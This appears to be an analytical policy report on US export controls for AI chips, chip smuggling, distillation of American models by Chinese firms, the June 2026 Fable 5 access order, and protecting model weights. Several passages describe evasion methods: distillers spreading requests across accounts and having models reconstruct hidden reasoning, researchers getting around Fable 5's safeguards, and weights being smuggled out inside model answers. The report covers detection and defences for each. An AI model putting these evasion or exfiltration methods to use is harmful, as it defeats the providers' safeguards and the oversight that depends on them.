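BIS now reads an older control as covering some rentals below the cap. It says that since 2023 exporters have needed a licence if a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with 1,000 H100s would break that rule by renting 501 of them to a Chinese company, although 501 is well under the cap of 758. BIS has asked companies that misread the rule to report themselves. This may recover some control over past deals, but many of those companies had relied on BIS's earlier guidance that selling computing power as a service was not an export.

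WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Companies could use that history to challenge the rule in court. The National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent computing power there. American agencies can at least inspect such a site and order it to stop.

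The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was meant to prevent evasion through subsidiaries by extending the Entity List to companies that listed firms own. The US government suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rental cap doesn't depend on this rule, because it already takes account of a customer's ultimate parent, but a listed firm can still buy many other controlled goods through a subsidiary.

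### What investigators know about smuggling

Blocking legal chip sales makes smuggling more profitable. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide the chips' identity and destination, and investigators traced more than $50 million of the money to China. On the day of the Justice Department's announcement, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

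The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much less clear. It began as the foreign arm of a Chinese video-game developer and became a large customer of Nvidia. American authorities suspect that it helped Chinese companies get restricted chips. US officials inspected the company in person with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that, by the American account, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

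Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces a December 2025 statement in which the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence" of illicit transfers. Nvidia has also called the diversion claims "debunked". In November 2026 Megaspeed hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

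Singapore had opened its own investigation into possible false declarations over servers in February 2025. It found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed a crime. Financial Express' *Alice Huang barred from Singapore* (2026) reports that the authorities nevertheless gave her a stern warning for playing down her role, barred her from returning, and are still investigating the company and six people. The case drew far more attention after reports that she had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Some reports called her a Chinese spy, but the US attorney general said his department had reached no conclusion, and Beijing rejected the claim.

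Megaspeed is accused both of sending chips to China and of letting Chinese customers remotely use chips that stayed in South-East Asia. The first would break American rules under any interpretation. The second could break the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it, even if an inspector found every chip in place. The inspections Megaspeed cites would therefore be much better evidence against the first accusation than the second.

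Prosecutions reveal only part of the trade. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. They inferred these figures from news reports, sellers' claims and other indirect evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, has estimated that the computing power smuggled over several years equals that of a few hundred thousand to well over a million H100s. The two estimates can't be averaged because they cover different periods and use different units. Both depend on judgments about how many smugglers remain undetected.

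At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, the $160 million in the Hao Global case would have bought roughly 5,300 to 6,400 chips, or about 4 per cent of CNAS's central estimate for a single year. Smuggling at the estimated scale could supply several frontier training clusters if the chips were concentrated in a few places. If they were spread among many small buyers, any one programme would gain only part of that computing power.

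### The effect on Chinese AI companies

Smugglers' prices are some evidence that the controls restrict supply. In July 2025 the Financial Times found that dealers had sold at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in China in three months. They charged about 50% more than American buyers paid for similar servers. If anyone in China could easily get the chips, competition would have removed most of that premium. Part of the premium pays for the smugglers' risk, so it doesn't measure how many more chips Chinese companies would buy in an open market.

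Epoch AI catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent. The catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have good reason to keep theirs off such lists. It also sorted machines by location, so those that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count as China's. But it would take a great many uncounted machines to close a fivefold gap. American companies also had more money to spend, so the controls do not account for the whole gap.

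Chinese AI companies say that chips are scarce. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less on equipment than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or excuse a weak product, but Tencent's statement is harder to dismiss because it was bad news for its shareholders.

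Huawei, the main Chinese supplier of AI chips, has not filled the gap. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If all were 910Cs, which have a TPP of about 12,800, they would equal about 160,000 H100s. That is close to CNAS's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled in the previous year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Both figures are uncertain, because Kessler was defending the controls and so had a reason to give a low number, and Huawei may not deliver all the chips it plans to make.

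Some of Huawei's output relied on foreign-made processor dies that it obtained despite American restrictions. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's AI chips. Huawei got them through other companies. Each 910C contains two dies, so two million would have been enough for about a million chips. The November rule also tightens the checks that foundries must make on a chip's designer, in response to this sort of purchase.

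The effect on the models is much smaller than the effect on hardware. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese developers made their training more efficient, and some trained their models on the outputs of American models, which saves computing power. But the shortage of computing power still limits what their models can do. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek admitted that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power.

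The controls have therefore probably limited the number of large models Chinese companies could train, and the number of people who could use them, more than the quality of the best one. That is a considerable success for a government worried about how widely a rival's army and industry can use AI. It helps much less against a group that needs only one good model, particularly since Chinese developers publish many of theirs.

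### Buying time or speeding up substitutes

Critics argue that the controls will leave the United States worse off in the end. When Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia, they had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and unfamiliar software. The ban gave Huawei guaranteed customers, whose money and feedback help it improve. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Nvidia wanted those sales back, but the mechanism he described is plausible. Once China makes enough good chips of its own, the United States will no longer be able to restrict its supply.

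Supporters reply that China had decided to replace foreign chips anyway. It set up a state investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial policy the next year. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them, so supporters conclude that China will back domestic suppliers whatever American policy is. They add that Huawei is limited mainly by production, not demand. China's manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

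The two sides disagree about which years matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that China could import 100 units of computing power a year without controls. Controls reduce its supply to 40 units in the first year, but domestic production then grows by 25 per cent annually, giving China 50 units in the second year, about 98 in the fifth and 122 in the sixth. China loses about 170 units over the first five years, but from the sixth it has more than it would have imported, all of it beyond American control. The controls were worth having if those five years are decisive, either because AI helps to build better AI or because defenders use the time well. But if nothing important happens until the tenth year, the United States has given up its customers and its leverage for very little benefit.

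The example favours the critics by assuming that China would have built no chip industry without the controls. The more it would have built anyway, the less the controls have sped it up. The example also favours the supporters, because it leaves out smuggling and renting, which would reduce China's loss in the early years. The history of the H20 and H200 suggests that alternating between bans and sales is the worst policy, because a ban persuades Chinese companies to invest in substitutes and a later sale gives them the computing power that the ban was meant to deny.

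On present evidence, chip controls seem to have delayed the transfer of AI capabilities, mainly because controls on manufacturing equipment held back substitute chips. If China's factories overcome their shortage of machines and memory, chip controls will delay the transfer much less.

### Signs that a control is failing

Governments need earlier evidence than the release of a surprisingly good model. A falling price premium on banned chips in China suggests that they have become easier to get. It can also mean that buyers prefer a newer chip or a domestic one, so officials should compare prices with Huawei's sales. Repairs are less ambiguous evidence. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month. Chips fail only after someone has used them, so a steady repair trade suggests that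 many more are in service.

Electricity use can show whether imported chips are where they should be. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a data centre that has imported 10,000 of these chips should need about 12.5 megawatts, before cooling. If its meter shows four megawatts, most of the chips are idle, still in boxes or somewhere else. An inspector could find out which by visiting. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, which would make this comparison routine. Inspectors would still need customer records to detect a chip that stays in Malaysia but is used by a forbidden customer, because that chip uses the expected amount of power.

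The third kind of evidence is a model that its developer could not have trained on permitted hardware. Developers often describe their equipment in technical papers, and some number formats run efficiently only on particular chips. In February 2026 Reuters quoted a senior American official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules barred from China. The official did not say how the government knew.

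Evidence that a Chinese model was trained on advanced American chips doesn't show that a control failed unless it also shows when the chips were bought and where they were used. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and its H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. A Chinese model trained on Blackwell chips might have been trained in a data centre abroad. The government should look for smugglers if the chips were in China, and at who rented them if they were in Malaysia.

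## Stopping extraction through access to models

A company that can't get enough chips can save some computation by distilling someone else's model, which means training its own model on the other's answers. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models in the United States, calls this a shortcut to more compute in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thinks getting access to a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

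### How one model learns from another

Quanta Magazine traces distillation to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, who wanted to replace a cumbersome group of models with a single one. They trained a smaller "student" model on the probabilities that the larger "teacher" model assigned to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so distillers now mostly use the text of its answers.

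A distiller starts by choosing questions. For *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started with math competition problems. They removed problems that relied on pictures, required a proof or had no recorded answer, and kept those with a numerical answer, which a program can check.

The distiller then collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning, because the steps teach the student more than the result alone. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 models and showed users only a summary. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the Shanghai researchers had o1-mini, a smaller version, expand the summaries into something closer to the hidden original. The distiller then filters out wrong or careless answers.

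Finally, the developer trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. If the student assigns probability p to the teacher's next token, the error is −ln p, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error over all the answers. For example, if training raises the probability of a token from 10 to 60 per cent, the error for that token falls from 2.3 to 0.5.

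The Shanghai student solved 13 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21. On 500 easier problems, the student scored 87.2 per cent, against 85.5 for o1-preview and 90.0 for o1-mini. The student's lead over o1-preview is small enough to be luck, and it still scored below o1-mini, which had apparently taught it. Huang and colleagues left the student's earlier scores out of this comparison, so we can't tell how much it gained from the teacher.

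The 10,750 bilingual examples come from a separate experiment with a general-purpose Alibaba model. The model's scores on two tests of open-ended questions rose from 77.2 to 87.2 and from 81.6 to 88.0, although the examples were all about mathematics. But it did no better on short factual questions, and its score on a Chinese test of general facts fell from 69.1 to 62.7. The student model seems to have learned how to work through a question without gaining the teacher's factual knowledge.

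### Why one account looks ordinary

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude all day could reach within a month.

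A single prompt used for extraction can look ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as many honest customers might. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. An investigator would have had to compare many accounts to notice these patterns.

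Usage varied widely around the average. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account. One reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges, while DeepSeek made about 150,000, less than one per cent of the total.

Lambert regards DeepSeek's share as negligible. For the other two companies, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable set of examples for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens, so he thinks the two companies collected enough to improve their models noticeably.

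Anthropic detected MiniMax's extraction campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that waits several weeks to study how people use a new model may therefore lose much of what it wanted to protect.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other providers. It has not published the underlying records, and it competes with these companies and supports chip controls against China. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a congressional committee that month, saying DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

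Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The Shanghai experiment gives this only weak support, because the student's overall safety score fell only slightly, from 94.3 to 93.0 per cent. However, Alibaba had already trained the student to be safe, and mathematics problems were unlikely to undo much of that training. A student that learns to write software exploits from its teacher's answers could lose more of it.

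### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They advised American developers to look for unusual patterns of use, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another and with cloud companies.

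The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models were available.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
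| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. The most likely explanation for the dates is that the agencies combined several versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.2 that December, and every model in the table was available by then. Even so, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the agencies' own period ended.

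The agencies' best-known claim is that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing the chip time for training the original V3 at $2 an hour, and said that it excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was certainly incomplete. But data collected from Claude or Grok in 2025 can't have added to the cost of a model released in 2024, so only the OpenAI models on the list could support the agencies' claim.

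Moonshot could have extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, as the agencies say, but it had little time to do so. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives 16 July as the date of K3's announcement. Fable 5 was offline for much of that time, so Moonshot had about 18 days of public access. That is long enough to collect examples for the last stages of training, but Fable 5 can have contributed little to K3's basic training, which would have begun much earlier for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters.

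These problems make the advisory unreliable evidence of which Chinese model learned from which American one. The campaigns may still have happened, especially as Anthropic and OpenAI had already described some of them.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless the next day, though most of its reply defends distillation in general. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry accuses Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also considers American developers' geographical restrictions unfair.

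The charge of double standards is fair if Washington objects to distillation itself, but weaker if it objects to distillation without permission. Chinese developers usually publish their models for others to build on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Still, breaking a company's terms of use falls far short of a national security offence, and The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal in itself.

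### How much of China's progress it explains

The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents is better evidence of how common distillation is in China than of its effect on the best models. Reuters found distillation in academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is appealing because a developer can pay for an expensive answer once and then reuse it.

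Reuters found no government instruction to distil American models. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies encouraged distillation as part of a plan to spread AI through manufacturing, but manufacturers can distil Chinese models as well as American ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes papers on how to distil without detection, many of them by researchers affiliated with the Chinese military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

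Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The sceptics' best argument concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that the largest gains now come from this stage, and that a model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's. Distilled answers help it get started, but DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason without them, though less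 efficiently. The developer also says that Chinese companies could pay local experts to write examples, as American companies already do, and that they distil mainly because it costs less.

If so, distillation could be central to how these companies work without being the main cause of their progress. It explains their progress only to the extent that they would have made less using other methods. Reinforcement learning needs chips, and writing examples takes experts and time, so distillation might still save months for a company short of chips and experts.

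The quality of the resulting models is also disputed. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Huang and colleagues also think a student model cannot surpass its teacher. Lambert disagrees in Interconnects, noting that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model once outperformed the larger Opus. He attributes much of this to distillation inside the company. A student model that keeps learning on its own can surpass its teacher.

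A controlled experiment could settle part of this. Researchers would train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one on answers from an American model and the other on its own best attempts or on human examples. The difference in their scores on new, unpublished problems would show how much the American answers had added. Olmo's developers could run this test because they control the whole training process, but the result might not apply to a much larger Chinese model.

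Records of actual training would be better evidence, and both sides have them. American providers know which answers they sent to suspected accounts, and Chinese developers know which of those answers they used, but neither has much reason to publish this. An outsider could look for a watermark instead. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes methods for hiding a statistical signal in a teacher's answers that can later be detected in the student. A strong signal would show that the student had learned from the teacher, but not how much the teacher's answers had improved it. The student might also have learned indirectly, from the large amount of text on the web that American models wrote.

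The most direct test of Washington's view would be for American providers to block most distillation for a year. If Chinese models then fell much further behind than their recent lag of about seven months, that view would look right. If the lag hardly changed, that would suggest Chinese developers had good substitutes.

### The defences and what they cost

Providers can start by checking who their customers are. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it has tightened its checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that distillers most often exploited. But a customer who passes every check can resell access to someone who would fail them. Stricter checks also turn away honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to share them with an AI company.

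Detection depends on patterns of use. The three agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately run at their limits and for individual subscriptions as busy as a large company's. Anthropic also uses classifiers, small automated models that check for signs of distillation. A distiller who spreads requests over several providers may not stand out at any one, so the agencies want providers to compare records. American developers have begun to share information in what Bloomberg called a "rare collaboration", according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. To do this, providers have to keep more data about their customers and let more people see it.

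Shared records help little against a small, narrow campaign. At 670 exchanges per account, eight accounts could collect the 5,000 answers used in Shanghai. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes attacks that copy a capability with a few thousand questions for tens of dollars, and notes that each question looks the same to the provider as a legitimate one. Detection may therefore limit a company that wants to copy many skills, but not a small group that wants one.

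Hiding a model's reasoning deprives distillers of the most useful training material. OpenAI has done this since o1, and Google later did the same with Gemini. However, users then can't check the reasoning when an answer looks wrong. The Shanghai researchers still got something useful out of a model whose reasoning was hidden, and both Anthropic and the agencies describe campaigns in which distillers had models reconstruct their hidden reasoning. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation more laborious and the copies less faithful, but doesn't prevent distillation.

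A provider can also change the answers themselves. Antidistillation sampling alters how the model chooses among plausible next words, to keep its answers useful to readers but make them bad training material. In the tests in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), settings strong enough to weaken a model trained on the answers usually made the protected model significantly worse too. The paper argues that few providers will accept this, because customers prefer better models even if they are less well protected.

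Researchers also disagree about when such a defence counts as successful. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that whether antidistillation sampling succeeds depends on what they assume about the attacker's budget and use of the service. A newer proposal, *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), varies the style of the answers instead, which requires less computation. Its designers acknowledge that any method of this kind risks making the answers sound less natural.

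The agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers, which would spare most customers. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Distillers are rare, so a provider could flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 21,600 distillers and 99,760 honest customers, so 82 per cent of those receiving altered answers would be honest customers.

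If the provider acted only on groups of accounts that shared payment details and timing, it might wrongly flag only one in 10,000 honest customers. It would then alter the answers of about 1,000 honest customers, fewer than 5 per cent of those flagged. A programmer or hospital that relied on a secretly worsened answer could still suffer real harm, so the agencies' recommendation to alter answers becomes fair to customers only once their recommendations on detection and sharing work well.

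Refusing all requests on a subject is more honest and, for a narrow capability, probably more effective. Anthropic blocks many cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, and these safeguards have reportedly stopped a rival's attempt to distil the model's cyber skills. They also block people who only want to repair software. A provider could go further and offer the model only inside its own products, without selling direct access. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will do this soon, because direct access is too important to the business.

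### Taking a model offline in June 2026

The US government imposed a much blunter restriction on access to models that summer, for reasons that had little to do with distillation. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected organisations working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, in the United States or abroad.

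The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it took both versions offline for everyone. Better login checks would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many companies build a model into their own software, so Anthropic's customers would also have had to check their users and employees.

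The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, but never for anything this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order applied to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

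It was also doubtful whether access to a model is an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights. For years Commerce had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether distillation could support the government's case, since a user who asks enough questions can copy some of what the model does. The essay is sceptical because the rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

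An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Three days later Commerce let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5. Both had been offline for 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing.

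The shutdown probably denied hostile actors very little. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. Anthropic ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, though Commerce's testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were strong. Anyone who had collected answers before 12 June also kept them.

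A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, unlike a published one, but in this case Anthropic could do so only by cutting off its American users too. The government may hesitate to disrupt them again, even though Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the agency had "tools at our disposal" if other developers did not cooperate (S&P Global, 2026). If providers learn to verify nationality quickly, such an order will disrupt fewer Americans, and governments may be more willing to issue one.

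## Protecting weights and know-how, and deciding what to publish

A provider can cut off access to a hosted model only while nobody else has the weights. A thief who copies the weights no longer needs an account to use the model, and nobody needs one once the developer publishes them. Know-how is even harder to contain, because employees carry it in their heads.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels that are the usual measure of protection against theft. Each level describes the strongest attacker a developer could expect to keep out.

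| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
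| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Attackers could get at the weights in 38 distinct ways, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. For example, they might exploit unpatched software or bribe an employee. A developer that closes one route may still be exposed to many others. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

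It is hard to establish how close the leading developers come to RAND's security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, they do not state their level publicly, and researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Anthropic has disclosed more than most. In May 2025 it introduced over 100 security controls for its Claude Opus 4 model, aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, although RAND's SL3 covers insiders. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. A developer that does not disclose such limits is not necessarily more secure.

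One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes about nine days to send, compared with about two hours on a gigabit connection. The limit hardly affects customers who want text, since a token is only about 32 bits. Ten megabits per second could carry roughly 300,000 tokens per second, as much as 60 servers would produce at 5,000 tokens per second each.

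Model weights are hard to steal gradually, because a thief with only a third of the file can do little with it, and the developer can count every byte that leaves, whoever sends it. A thief who used only one per cent of the connection to avoid attention would need two and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete. But a limit on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive, and developers themselves have to move weights between data centres. An attacker who controls a server could also hide pieces of the file in the model's ordinary-looking answers. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed recomputing a sample of the answers and checking for word choices that the model would be very unlikely to make. They estimated that this would slow such a theft more than 200-fold.

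### What courts have established

The clearest proven theft involved documents about infrastructure, not model weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026), he took more than 2,000 pages, which described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Someone who had stolen only a weights file would lack this know-how.

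Prosecutors showed that Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year, starting in May 2022, while talking to a Chinese start-up about a senior job and then founding his own company in China. Google discovered the uploads only after he had finished them.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Justice Department called this the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China. Attributing the theft to China goes further than the verdict, because economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, but not that the government asked for the theft.

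Prosecutors brought a second case involving Google in February 2026, charging three engineers in California with taking trade secrets from Google and other companies and sending some of the material to Iran. The charges remain unproved. The alleged secrets concern processor security and cryptography rather than AI models. According to the indictment, the defendants photographed computer screens, which would leave no record of a file transfer.

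There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter with it. Even if the report is true, access to a model is different from having its weights. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak reassurance, because companies seldom volunteer such news. In early 2023, a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, and the public learned of it only when The New York Times reported it more than a year later.

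### Know-how and the price of secrecy

Know-how leaks in the smallest steps. A researcher can pass on a useful training method by answering a question at a conference, and the listener may not realise how useful it is until later. Nobody has to steal anything, and no single conversation would justify a government response.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which an adversary could obtain algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. They recommend compartmentalisation, which means letting each employee see only what the job requires and separating the groups that hold different parts of a method. A leak is less likely when fewer people know a method. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee who knows it has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know it, the chance of at least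 one leak that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent if only 20 people know it.

But the other 180 people might have found a flaw in the method or combined it with an idea of their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for know-how, similar to those for weights. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary business practice. The upper two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would take years to prepare. A company that adopted all of them might lose researchers, along with their knowledge, to less restrictive competitors.

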